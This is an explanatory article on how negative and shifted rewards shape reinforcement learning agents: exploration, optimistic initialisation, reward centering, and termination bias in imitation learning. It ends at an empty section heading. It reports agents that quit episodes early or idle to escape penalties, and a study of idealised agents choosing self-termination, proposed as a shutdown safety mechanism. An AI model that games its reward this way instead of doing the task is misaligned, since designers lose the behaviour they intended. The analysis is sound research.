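# Large negative rewards and conservative, exploration-averse policies in reinforcement learning agents

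## Rewards, penalties and the four behaviours in question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher numbers. Designers often use negative numbers to mark what they want to prevent, such as a robot falling over or a car hitting another car. Some programs that learn this way end up doing very little. They stand still, end the task as quickly as they can, or never explore past the point where they first received a penalty.

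A negative reward does not by itself make a learner cautious. The suspicion that heavy punishment produces timid learners that are worse at solving problems comes from animals and people, whose attention and range of action narrow under threat. A learner's caution depends more on where the penalty falls, what the learner encountered first, and how it turns experience into behaviour. In one standard textbook case, a harsher penalty makes the optimal behaviour more reckless.

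### The agent and its estimates

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number and can be negative. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one run of the task, which ends when the agent reaches a terminal state or runs out of time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a terminal state as one that leads only to itself and gives zero reward. An agent that reaches one can therefore receive no further rewards or penalties.

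The agent's target is the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, which makes the faster route worth slightly more. Discounting also shrinks penalties, so an agent gains by delaying them. With the same γ, a penalty of −100 that is 100 steps away counts as about −37.

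Reward is immediate, while value concerns the long run. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the value of a state as the reward an agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. The agent has to estimate these values from experience. Its estimate of the reward it will accumulate after taking a given action in a given state is called a Q-value. A Q-value can be badly wrong, and an agent ordinarily corrects it only by taking the action again.

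An agent has to balance exploitation, taking the action with the highest estimated value, against exploration, trying actions or visiting states whose value it does not yet know well. The simplest way to explore is to pick a random action some small fraction of the time. If that fraction is 10% and there are four actions, the agent takes any particular unfavoured action on 2.5% of steps. If crossing a strip of ground with low estimated value takes five specific unfavoured actions in a row, the agent will cross it about once in a hundred million attempts.

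The two families of learning method relevant here respond differently to a bad outcome. Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, keeps a Q-value for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the Q-value of the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A bad outcome lowers that Q-value, and once it drops below the Q-value of an alternative, the agent picks the alternative except when it explores.

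A policy-gradient learner adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. It makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected and less likely if it led to a worse one. Because the probabilities must sum to one, making an action less likely makes the other actions more likely, including some for which the agent has little evidence.

A Q-learner can need many more tries to recover from a large penalty than from a small one. Suppose an action ends the episode, its Q-value starts at 0, and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the outcome. A penalty of −1 on the first try lowers the estimate to −0.1, and a penalty of −100 lowers it to −10. If the alternatives are still at 0, the action ranks last in both cases, so the immediate effect on behaviour is the same. But if the first outcome was a fluke and every later try would give a reward of +1, the estimate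 needs one more try to rise above zero from −0.1 and 23 from −10. An agent that has stopped choosing the action is unlikely to make those 23 tries.

### What counts as a large penalty

A penalty is large only relative to the other rewards the agent has received. Multiplying every reward in a task by ten multiplies every return by ten, so the ranking of policies does not change. The raw scale can still disturb the training of a neural network, because larger errors produce larger changes to its weights, but this is a problem of numerical stability and has little to do with caution.

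*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) uses a practice environment called cliffworld, where walking off the cliff brings −100, reaching the goal brings +50, and every other state brings −1. The designer knows all three values and can see that the penalty for falling is twice the size of the reward for reaching the goal. An agent that has never reached the goal has received only −1s and −100s, so it has no +50 to weigh against the fall.

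By the same reasoning, a penalty that looks trivial can be large. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) deducted 1/128 of a point for each false step in a task where success earned one point. Until an agent first succeeds, that penalty is the only nonzero reward it receives.

Cliffworld also contains both uniform and selective penalties. Its −1 is close to a uniform penalty, which is the same negative reward on every step whatever the agent does. MountainCar, a standard puzzle in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, is a purer case. One version in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) gives −1 per step and 0 at the goal. Cliffworld's −100 for the cliff is a selective penalty, which applies only to some states or actions.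 An agent can escape a uniform penalty only by ending the episode, but it can escape a selective one by avoiding those states or actions, and it can do so indefinitely if the task contains states with no penalty. A set of such states, where the agent receives no penalty and makes no progress, is a zero-cost region.

### Four behaviours and how to tell them apart

Calling an agent timid can refer to any of four behaviours: ending episodes early, doing nothing, avoiding exploration, or showing risk aversion, which means rejecting gambles that would earn more reward on average. In a small example gridworld, the agent moves one square at a time across a board. It starts in a corner where no square carries a penalty. A door near the start ends the episode for zero reward. The goal is on the far side, and the agent can reach it by a slow, safe route or a quick one past squares with heavy penalties.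 Episodes stop after 100 steps.

| Behaviour | What an observer sees | A change that tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending episodes early | Short episodes; the agent leaves by the nearest exit, even a worthless one | Make every step pay +1 instead of −1 and retrain: the agent should stop leaving |
| Doing nothing | Episodes run to the time limit; the agent stays put or paces between a few free squares | Charge as much for waiting as for moving |
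| Avoiding exploration | The set of visited squares stops growing early in training | Start some episodes next to the goal, then see whether the agent heads there from its usual start |
| Risk aversion | The agent has taken both routes many times and keeps to the safer one, though it pays less on average | Keep the averages and remove the spread: the agent should switch |

The test for early endings follows *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks. One of its environments has three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Quitting is sensible in the −1 version, but an agent that also quits in the +1 version has a built-in bias towards ending early. *DERAIL* aims the test at imitation learning, where the program infers rewards from demonstrations and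 can accidentally make them all negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses the term "termination bias" for the tendency to finish as soon as possible to stop the negative rewards, and attributes it to the terminal state's implicit reward of zero.

Risk aversion is the behaviour most easily confused with a lack of information. Suppose the safe route always gives a reward of 4, while the quick one gives 12 half the time and −2 the other half, an average of 5. An ordinary agent with accurate estimates takes the quick route because it maximises average return. An agent that still avoids the quick route after trying both hundreds of times is risk-averse, whereas one that tried it once, got −2 and never went back has too little data to estimate the average. Both agents choose the safe route, so an observer needs the record of past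 visits to tell them apart.

The categories can also overlap. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a Q-learning agent with a neural network on Island Navigation, a gridworld in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, which brings a penalty and ends the episode. The agent explored at first, then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the 100-step limit. It had no action for staying in place, so this was the closest it could get to standing still. Someone who saw only the trained agent would classify this as doing nothing, but the training record also shows exploration shrinking after the early penalties, with low Q-values for all squares, both risky and safe.

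### Optimal for a bad reward, or stuck below the optimum

An agent that stays in a corner may have found the best policy under the reward its designer wrote, in which case the designer should change the reward. Or the agent may have failed to find a better policy under that same reward, in which case the reward may be fine and the problem is how the agent learns. Murphy similarly distinguishes a misspecified reward, which an agent can maximise without doing what the designer hoped, from a correct reward that is hard to optimise.

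A grid that Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, works through gives clean examples of optimal behaviour that looks strange. It has three rows and four columns, one exit worth +1 and, next to it, another worth −1. A robot starts in the far corner, and one move in five slips sideways. Every other square carries the same step reward, and Gao sets out how the optimal policy changes with it:

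- Between −0.0221 and 0, the robot takes no risk at all. Next to the bad exit it steers into a wall, over and over, because from there no slip can carry it into the −1.
- At −0.04 it takes the long way round to stay clear of the bad exit, but accepts a small chance of slipping in.
- Between −0.0850 and −0.4278 it takes the shortest route to the +1 and runs the risk.
- Below −1.6284 it generally makes for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1.

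A larger uniform step penalty makes the optimal policy less careful. For example, suppose the step reward is −2, the robot never slips, and it starts in the corner directly above the bad exit. Leaving at once gives a return of −1. Reaching the good exit means crossing three more squares, for a return of 3 × (−2) + 1 = −5. Taking the bad exit is therefore optimal, and whoever chose the step reward of −2 is responsible for that behaviour.

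Reward functions with the same optimal policy can differ in how quickly a learner reaches that policy, and in whether it reaches it at all. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, drew about ten million random reward functions for a grid of the same design and kept the roughly 5,000 whose optimal policy matched a chosen target. Q-learning approached that target at widely different speeds depending on which of the 5,000 it trained on. Sowerby and colleagues also computed a reward function with a penalty of 0.0223 per step, a reward of 0.6119 for the goal and a penalty of 1 for the bad exit. It produced 88,364 correct actions in 100,000 steps, modestly more than the 83,666 produced by the usual values of 0.04, 1 and 1, which give the same optimal policy.

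The pacing agent on the island is stuck, because it failed to find a better policy that was available to it. Mani and colleagues trained a second agent under the same rewards but gave it the distance from each square to the nearest water as an extra input, and it learned to reach the goal. Both agents already received a picture of the whole board, so the extra input added no new information.

Malegaonkar and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. In their task, an agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error, and a false step sends it back to the start. They compared six kinds of network, five with some form of memory and one without. When only success was rewarded, the six reached the goal in 6% to 20% of episodes. With a penalty of 1/128 per false step, all six fell to 0% and spent their episodes in squares that carried no penalty. Success was almost certainly still worth pursuing,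 since twenty false steps would subtract only 0.16 from a reward of 1. Adding an exploration bonus, an extra reward for novelty during training, raised the two strongest networks to between 55% and 59%. One of the two bonuses tested was only 0.3 times the penalty per step, so it cannot have worked simply by outweighing the penalty.

"Stuck" may still be the wrong word for the weakest of the six, the network without memory, which reached the goal in only 6% of episodes even when mistakes carried no penalty. If it could do no better, then, ignoring discounting, the penalties for about eight false steps per episode would cancel its reward, and with more false steps than that, its best option would be to stay put. For a network that succeeds 58% of the time, the threshold would be about 74 false steps. Whether a motionless agent has failed to find the best policy therefore depends partly on which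 policies it can carry out.

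## When a negative reward discourages exploration and when it encourages it

The agents that got stuck in the island and path-finding tasks received a penalty in some squares and none in others. A penalty on every step leaves no penalty-free squares to settle in, and it can encourage exploration instead. An agent that learns by estimating values often tries more actions with a small penalty on every step than it would without one.

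### What a uniform penalty leaves unchanged

Take a task that never ends and add the same number b to every reward. The return becomes

G′ = (r₀ + b) + γ(r₁ + b) + γ²(r₂ + b) + … = G + b(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G + b/(1 − γ)

Adding b = −1 to every reward, with γ = 0.99, lowers every value by 100. The drop is the same in every state and under every policy, so an action that was better by 3 is still better by 3, and the best policy doesn't change. The shift therefore gives the agent no reason to be more careful.

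The offset that all state values share can be much larger than the differences that matter. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states in which one move earns a reward of +3 and the other two earn 0. The state values are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92 with γ = 0.8, and 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 with γ = 0.99. The gap between the best and worst states shrinks only from 2.2 to 2.0, while the shared offset grows from 5 to 100.

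The argument holds only if the task never ends. If episodes can end, the total a policy collects from b depends on how many steps its episodes last, so a penalty per step favours policies that finish quickly, including those that finish by quitting. Naik and colleagues point to a gridworld that gives −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all zero, so wandering forever is as good as reaching the goal. If reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, a penalty per step is harmless because the designer wants the agent to finish sooner.

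### Why a charge on every step can increase exploration

A reward shift that doesn't change the best policy can still change how the agent learns it. Suppose a Q-learning agent makes one choice per episode and is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest estimate. Its estimates all start at 0, and its learning rate is 0.5, so each update moves an estimate halfway to the reward received. If the first action earns −1, its estimate falls to −0.5, and the agent tries a different action next because the untried ones are still at 0. If the first action earns +1, its estimate rises to +0.5, and the agent repeats it.

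A greedy agent chooses among three levers that always pay 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Its estimates start at zero and move halfway towards each payment. If it happens to start with the first lever, its estimate for that lever rises to 0.1 and it never tries the other two. Subtracting 1 from every payment makes the levers pay −0.8, −0.5 and −0.2. The first lever's estimate then falls to −0.4, so the agent tries the second. That lever's estimate falls to −0.25, so the agent tries the third. The third lever's estimate falls to −0.1 and then drifts towards −0.2, but remains the highest of the three. The agent has found the best lever in three pulls without random exploration.

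The minus sign matters here only because the estimates started at zero. If they had started at −100, a reward of −1 would have raised the first lever's estimate, and the agent would have kept pulling that lever. If they had started at +100, even a reward of +1 would have lowered the estimate, and the agent would have tried another lever. Starting the estimates above their true values so that untried actions look attractive is called optimistic initialisation. A uniform penalty has the same effect without changing the initial estimates.

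Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, show that the two are equivalent. The reason is easiest to see in Q-learning with a table of estimates. Let Q′ be the estimates of an agent that trains on the shifted rewards, and let Q = Q′ − b/(1 − γ) be the same estimates with the offset taken out. After each step the agent corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

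(r + b) + γ max Q′(next state) − Q′(this state, this action)

Writing this in terms of Q adds γb/(1 − γ) − b/(1 − γ), which is −b and cancels the b in the reward. What remains is the ordinary error for the unshifted task:

r + γ max Q(next state) − Q(this state, this action)

Both agents therefore make the same corrections from the same experience. They also choose the same actions, since subtracting a constant does not change which estimate is highest. Only their starting points differ, because Q′ = 0 corresponds to Q = −b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from the reward at every step is the same as keeping the original rewards and starting every estimate at +100. Adding 1 at every step is the same as starting every estimate at −100, so whatever the agent tries first looks much better than what it has not tried.

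The effect is less reliable with a neural network. In a table, an action keeps its starting estimate until the agent tries it. A network uses the same weights for many states, so lowering the estimate for one state can also lower it for similar states that the agent has never visited, and the optimism can disappear before the agent reaches them. Sun and colleagues assume that the network's estimates stay near their starting values for sufficiently unfamiliar states. They call this a mild assumption, but only experiments can show whether it is mild in a given task.

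### Experiments with shifted rewards

Sun and colleagues began with a maze in which the agent gets +1 at the far corner and nothing anywhere else. Subtracting a constant from every reward made Q-learning find the goal much faster, and it beat a method that counts visits and rewards the agent for going to rarely visited squares. In mazes of size 2, 5 and 10, ordinary random exploration did about as well, but at sizes 15 and 20 the agent needed either the subtracted constant or the visit counts.

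Sun and colleagues then tested deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the table in Q-learning with a neural network, on MountainCar and four navigation tasks. Shifting the reward by −0.5 improved on plain DQN. Adding an exploration bonus, of the kind that helped the agents in Malegaonkar and colleagues' task, made DQN worse. The bonus came from random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network and gives a larger bonus where the prediction is worse. At the start of training everything is unfamiliar, so the bonus is close to its maximum of 1 everywhere. This acts as a uniform positive reward, which makes the agent conservative just when it should be exploring. When they subtracted a constant so that the bonus never rose above zero, DQN with the bonus outperformed plain DQN.

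A moderate shift worked best. Of the constants Sun and colleagues tried on these tasks, from −0.05 to −10, those between −1 and −2.5 sped up learning markedly. The most extreme ones slowed it down, because the agent spent its limited training time investigating everything. The more optimistic an estimate is, the more times the agent must try the action to correct it. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an action that is really worth 0, an estimate that starts at 1 needs two tries to fall below 0.5, and one that starts at 100 needs eight. *ReversedQ* (2026) reports the same problem in an algorithm that uses optimistic initialisation directly. Its predecessor started each estimate at twice the largest return still obtainable, and halving that had "a big impact". Sun and colleagues say they have no theory for choosing the constant.

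Positive shifts can also help in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. They make the agent avoid unfamiliar actions, which is the right policy when it cannot test whether those actions are worse than they look. Sun and colleagues got better policies by adding a positive constant, usually 8, to the rewards in such records, while negative shifts gave worse ones.

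In the paper's Humanoid experiments, where a simulated walking robot earns about 5 per step when it does well, subtracting 5 from every reward raised final performance by 60%, and adding 5 lowered it. The gain cannot be attributed to exploration alone, because the standard version of this task ends the episode when the robot falls, so the shift also changed the relative value of falling. The mazes provide clearer evidence because reaching the goal is the best thing an agent can do there with or without the shift.

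### Goal rewards and step penalties

Koenig and Simmons had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by counting the steps an agent needs to learn. They compared two ways of rewarding an agent for reaching a goal in a deterministic environment. The goal-reward version gives +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The action-penalty version subtracts 1 from every reward, so the agent gets −1 for each step until it arrives. The best policy in both is the shortest path. Sowerby and colleagues recount that when value estimates start at zero, learning a good policy from goal rewards can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. With action penalties, on the order of |A||S|² steps are enough, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states.

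Suppose an agent in a corridor of 20 squares has two actions, one that moves it forward and one that sends it back to the start. Under goal rewards, every estimate stays at zero until the first success, so the agent acts at random. It must pick the forward action 20 times in a row, which takes about two million steps on average, whereas |A||S|² is only 800. Under action penalties, each move the agent has made looks worse than those it has not made, so it works through the untried moves systematically.

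Sowerby and colleagues tested the idea on a corridor of 60 squares, where the wrong action moves the agent only one square back, with γ = 0.95. The agent learned the target policy faster under both step-penalty schemes, one of which added +1 at the goal, than under the goal reward alone. The researchers also measured the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best, which was about 0.0024 under goal rewards and 0.0485 under action penalties. A wide gap is generally thought to help learning, so the wider gap under penalties is a rival explanation for the faster learning.

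This is probably the wrong explanation for a table-based learner. The second gap is 20 times the first, a factor equal to 1/(1 − 0.95). Removing the offset from the penalised task, as before, turns it into the goal-reward task with the goal worth 20 and every estimate starting at 20. Dividing all of these numbers by 20 changes none of the agent's choices. It gives the original goal-reward task, with the gap back to its old size and estimates that start at 1, the highest value any state can have. The optimistic start is therefore the only real difference between the two versions.

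The choice between the two schemes also matters in robotics. In two standard tasks, a simulated robot arm has to reach a position or push an object to one, and it receives a reward of 0 for success and −1 otherwise. When Sun and colleagues changed the rewards to +1 for success and 0 otherwise, the arm learned far more slowly, although they ran each task only four times.

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* provides more recent evidence on a much larger scale. In its MountainCar experiments, the researchers trained 2,048 DQN agents per condition in an extended valley with a deep trap on the side away from the goal. During training, the car was sometimes returned to its starting point at random. When the only reward was +1 at the goal, a moderate reset rate cut short useless trips into the trap, so the agents reached the goal more often. When every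 step gave a reward of −1, resets made almost no difference, and the most frequent resets were slightly harmful. The researchers conclude that with a step penalty, finding the goal was no longer the bottleneck.

The study tuned the learning rate and exploration schedule separately for each reward scheme, so it does not measure how much faster one is than the other. Its explanation is that the penalty gives the agent something to learn from on every step. Until the agent first reaches the goal, however, every step brings the same penalty, so the penalties give no information about where the goal is. They only record where the agent has already been, which is enough to push a value-based learner somewhere else.

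### Shaping and centering

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a goal, and it can go wrong if the agent finds a way to collect the extras without reaching it. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to rule this out. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(this state)

to the reward for each move. Over a long run, every potential along the way enters the discounted sum once with a plus and once with a minus, and only −Φ(starting state) survives. No action can change where the agent started, so the best policy stays the same. Suppose the potential rises by 1 for each square closer to the goal, and ignore discounting. A step forward then pays 1, a step back costs 1, and walking in circles earns nothing.

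A uniform penalty is the simplest case of potential-based shaping. If every state has a potential of 100 and γ = 0.99, each move earns 99 − 100 = −1. This also works for episodes that end, as long as the terminal state has a potential of 0. The final move then earns −100, which equals the discounted sum of an endless series of −1s, so the agent can't reduce its total penalty by ending the episode.

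Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the potentials, but how much it helps depends on the agent's starting value estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an ideal case in which each state's potential is its true value. After shaping, the best action in every state is worth 0 and every other action is worth less. If the estimates start at 0, an untried bad action looks as good as the best one, so the agent has to try it to learn that it is worse. If they start slightly below 0, the best action stands out as soon as the agent takes it. So when the reward already guides the agent toward the best actions, it learns faster from slightly pessimistic estimates than from optimistic ones, because there is little left to explore.

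Reward centering removes the offset by subtracting the agent's running estimate of its average reward from each reward before learning. Naik and colleagues tested this on a task with no end, in which an agent decides which jobs to admit to a set of servers. They made five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, which doesn't change the best policy. Ordinary Q-learning still behaved differently across the five versions, while centered Q-learning behaved much the same in all of them. With γ = 0.99, ordinary Q-learning's value estimates for the states it visited were around 268, compared with 0.42 with centering. An agent that must learn such a large common offset separately for every state and action can easily miss the small differences that should decide its choices.

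Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, repeated the test at a larger scale, with four algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks. Adding 100 to every reward damaged learning in nearly all of the 60 pairings of task and algorithm, and in about a dozen of them the agent ended up worse than one acting at random. Subtracting 100 had similar effects. Centering removed the harm from such offsets, and it also helped when there was no artificial offset:

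| Algorithm | Average improvement from centering |
|---|---|
| DDPG | 51.22% |
| TD3 | 21.87% |
| SAC | 158.09% |
| PPO | 8.51% |

The figure for SAC comes almost entirely from one swimming task, where the improvement was 2,273%. Without that task its average is about 7%.

An offset of −100 did as much damage as one of +100, which also limits what one can conclude from the smaller shifts. With γ = 0.99, an offset of 100 per step moves every value by 10,000. At that size the sign hardly matters, because the network's training goes into fitting the offset either way.

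### Learners and penalties that the result does not cover

The argument about starting estimates applies to agents that pick the action with the highest estimated value, which policy-gradient learners such as PPO do not do. The version of PPO that Wan and colleagues tested compares each action with the average of a recent batch, so a penalty applied to every action largely cancels out and gives no lasting push towards untried actions. Offsets can still hurt PPO because the network it uses to predict returns has to learn them. Adding 100 to every reward removed between 9% and 99% of PPO's advantage over random behaviour, depending on the task. However, Sun and colleagues mention earlier work in which PPO agents also learned better from rewards of 0 and −1 than from +1 and 0, which starting Q-values cannot straightforwardly explain.

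A reward's sign also predicts little about how well an agent performs when the rewards being compared are given in different states. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained PPO agents to protect simulated computer networks. Two of the reward schemes used only penalties, yet they produced quite different defenders. Agents that received −1 only when every machine was compromised did worst, and those that received −1 for each compromised machine did better. Agents that received +1 whenever no machine was compromised did better still, and combining that +1 with the −1 for total loss gave the best results.

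A uniform penalty has a similar effect on language models, even though they have no table of Q-values to initialise. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose repeatedly between three options and told them the rewards they had received so far. The options paid 75, 50 and 25 on average in one condition, and −25, −50 and −75 in the other, which is the same task shifted by −100. The models explored more when the rewards were negative. The researchers also ran a test in which they forced the first choice and varied its reward from −2 to 2. For Qwen3 and OLMo, the chance of switching to another option jumped once the reward fell below zero. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite showed this effect in only one setting.

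Austin and colleagues suggest that the models learned from their training text what rewards to expect, and that a negative number falls short of that expectation. The expectation would serve as a starting estimate. The experiments used only 10 to 20 repetitions per condition, and the researchers say that firm statistical claims need more.

These effects also depend on the penalty being uniform. A selective penalty can steer an agent away from what it needs to explore. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) studied a task with both kinds of penalty in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*. Their agent controlled an evolutionary algorithm, which searches for a hidden string of bits by generating and testing batches of candidates. At each step the agent chose the batch size, and its reward was the progress made minus the number of candidates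 tested. Large batches therefore drew large penalties, and the agent came to choose the smallest size almost everywhere, although larger batches work better late in the search. Raising the share of random choices from 20% to as much as 50% did not fix this.

Subtracting another 3 from every reward improved the agent's best policies. On strings of 100 bits, they needed an average of 644 tests with the original reward, 542 when Nguyen and colleagues subtracted 3, and 681 when they added 3. The best policy known needs 531. In an extended version of the study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), every negative shift again beat every positive one.

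Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploration, and the agent's policy did change far more during training with the shift than without it. But their episodes end when the search succeeds, so a constant penalty per step also penalises slow searches more. Small batches tend to need more steps, so the constant penalty partly offset the selective penalty that had driven the agent towards them. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from trying more batch sizes and how much from a reward that no longer favoured the smallest so heavily.

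## Ending the episode early to stop the penalties

If an agent has a way to end the episode, a penalty on every step can make quitting worth more than succeeding.

### Why the end of an episode is worth zero

The effect comes from one term in the learning rule. In *ReBound* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for fast driving, a collision ends the episode, and Q-learning moves its estimate towards the target

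y = r + γ(1 − d) max Q(next state, next action)

Here d is 1 if the step ends the episode and 0 otherwise, so on the last step the second term vanishes, leaving only r. The rule therefore values the future after the end at zero, without the designer having to choose that value. That zero is worse than continuing if continuing is worth +30, but better if it is worth −30.

Suppose a goal with a reward of +10 is nine steps away and a pit with a reward of −22 is one step away. Reaching either ends the episode, each step carries a penalty of c, and there is no discounting. Going to the goal gives a return of 10 − 9c, and going to the pit gives −22 − c.

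| Cost per step | Return from the goal | Return from the pit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −22 |
| 1 | 1 | −23 |
| 4 | −26 | −26 |
| 5 | −35 | −27 |

The pit is the better choice once c exceeds 4. This threshold is the 32-point difference between the two final rewards divided by the 8 extra steps needed to reach the goal. If the goal were 33 steps away, the threshold would be 1, so a step penalty that is harmless on a small map can lead an agent to choose the pit on a larger one.

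At c = 5, adding 5 to every step's reward makes the goal the better choice again. The return for the longer route, which leads to the goal, rises by 45, back to 10, and the return for the shorter one rises by 5, back to −22. Adding 6 is too much because each step then has a reward of +1. If episodes last at most 100 steps, the agent gets the highest return by wandering until the last step and then entering the goal, which earns 110 instead of the 19 it would get by going straight there.

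The designer could also increase the pit's penalty. At c = 5, any penalty above 30 makes the goal the better choice, but this only helps an agent that has found the goal. An agent that hasn't found it compares the pit with wandering until the time limit, which incurs a total penalty of 500, so the pit remains the better option until its penalty exceeds 495.

### A proof for idealised agents

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this result for AIμ, an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always maximises expected return. They define death as the point after which the agent takes no more actions and receives no more observations or rewards. They model environments as semimeasures, which assign probabilities that can add up to less than 1, and interpret the shortfall as the probability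 of death. For example, if the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next add up to 0.9, the probability of death is 0.1.

They first show that an agent with such a model behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, although that zero appears nowhere in the model. Two theorems follow:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. This assumes that some other action has a value different from zero. That value must then be positive, which beats the zero for death.
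- If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Every alternative has a negative value, so zero is the highest value on offer.

Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, makes death the best outcome and reverses the agent's behaviour. This happens because the agent receives no reward after death, and the subtraction leaves that implicit zero unchanged. If the designer represents death as an explicit state with its own reward, the shift lowers that reward too, and the agent's preference between living and dying stays the same.

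Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety mechanism, because an agent that became capable enough to end its own operation would do so instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

The theorems are about agents that no computer could run, and they assume that the agent knows which actions are fatal. A learner with only one life cannot find this out by trying them. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI, the version of the agent that has to learn about its environment, becomes ever more confident that the course of action it follows is safe, however dangerous it is, because it only observes histories in which it survived. In ordinary training, by contrast, the program restarts after every episode, so an agent can fall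 into the pit hundreds of times and accurately estimate the value of falling.

### Termination bias in imitation learning

In imitation learning, the sign of the reward can be an accident of the formula. The best-known method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner receives a higher reward the more its actions look like the expert's. There are three common ways to turn D into a reward:

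| Formula | Reward if D = 0.1 | Reward if D = 0.5 | Reward if D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three reward functions give higher values to behaviour that looks more like the expert's, and the reward after an episode ends is zero. The first is positive at every step, the second is negative at every step, and the third can take either sign. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) observed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the third still tends to be negative at the start of training, when the discriminator can easily tell the untrained agent from the expert. Agents therefore commonly learned to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

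Kostrikov and colleagues also measured how much an agent can achieve from the sign of the reward alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. The agent saw no demonstrations and received +0.69 on every step, whatever it did. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task can therefore come from bias in the reward rather than from imitation.

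*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* reports the same kind of test with negative rewards, in gridworlds where an agent can end the episode without completing the task. In the four-door task, opening any door ends the episode, but only opening the red one counts as success. In the two-door task, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In the lava task, touching lava ends the episode. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent succeeded.

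| Reward | Empty room | Four doors | Two doors | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative, discriminator fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Always negative, trained discriminator | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Either sign, trained discriminator | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Always positive, trained discriminator | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the clearest evidence of termination bias. Those agents received −0.69 on every step and had no information about the task. In the empty room, where the goal is the only exit, they succeeded every time. With four doors, they went to the nearest one. The study reports their success rate there as 25% in its text, the rate expected by chance, but 38% in its table. With two doors, they never succeeded. Agents with always-positive rewards instead kept going until the time limit.

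The evidence is weaker that a reward that can be positive or negative works better than one that is always negative. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, so the difference between 93% and 97% is about two episodes out of 60. In the lava task, the difference is about seven episodes.

The direction of the bias can differ between implementations of the same algorithm. In the three-state test from *DERAIL*, one implementation of GAIL matched the expert when every reward was −1 and did worse than random when every reward was +1, so it had a bias towards ending episodes. Two other implementations showed the reverse. A method that learns from comparisons between clips of behaviour matched the expert in some runs and acted at random in others. It compared clips of equal length, which all had the same total reward in this environment, so it learned nothing and kept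 its initial reward function.

### Cases in games, robots and software agents

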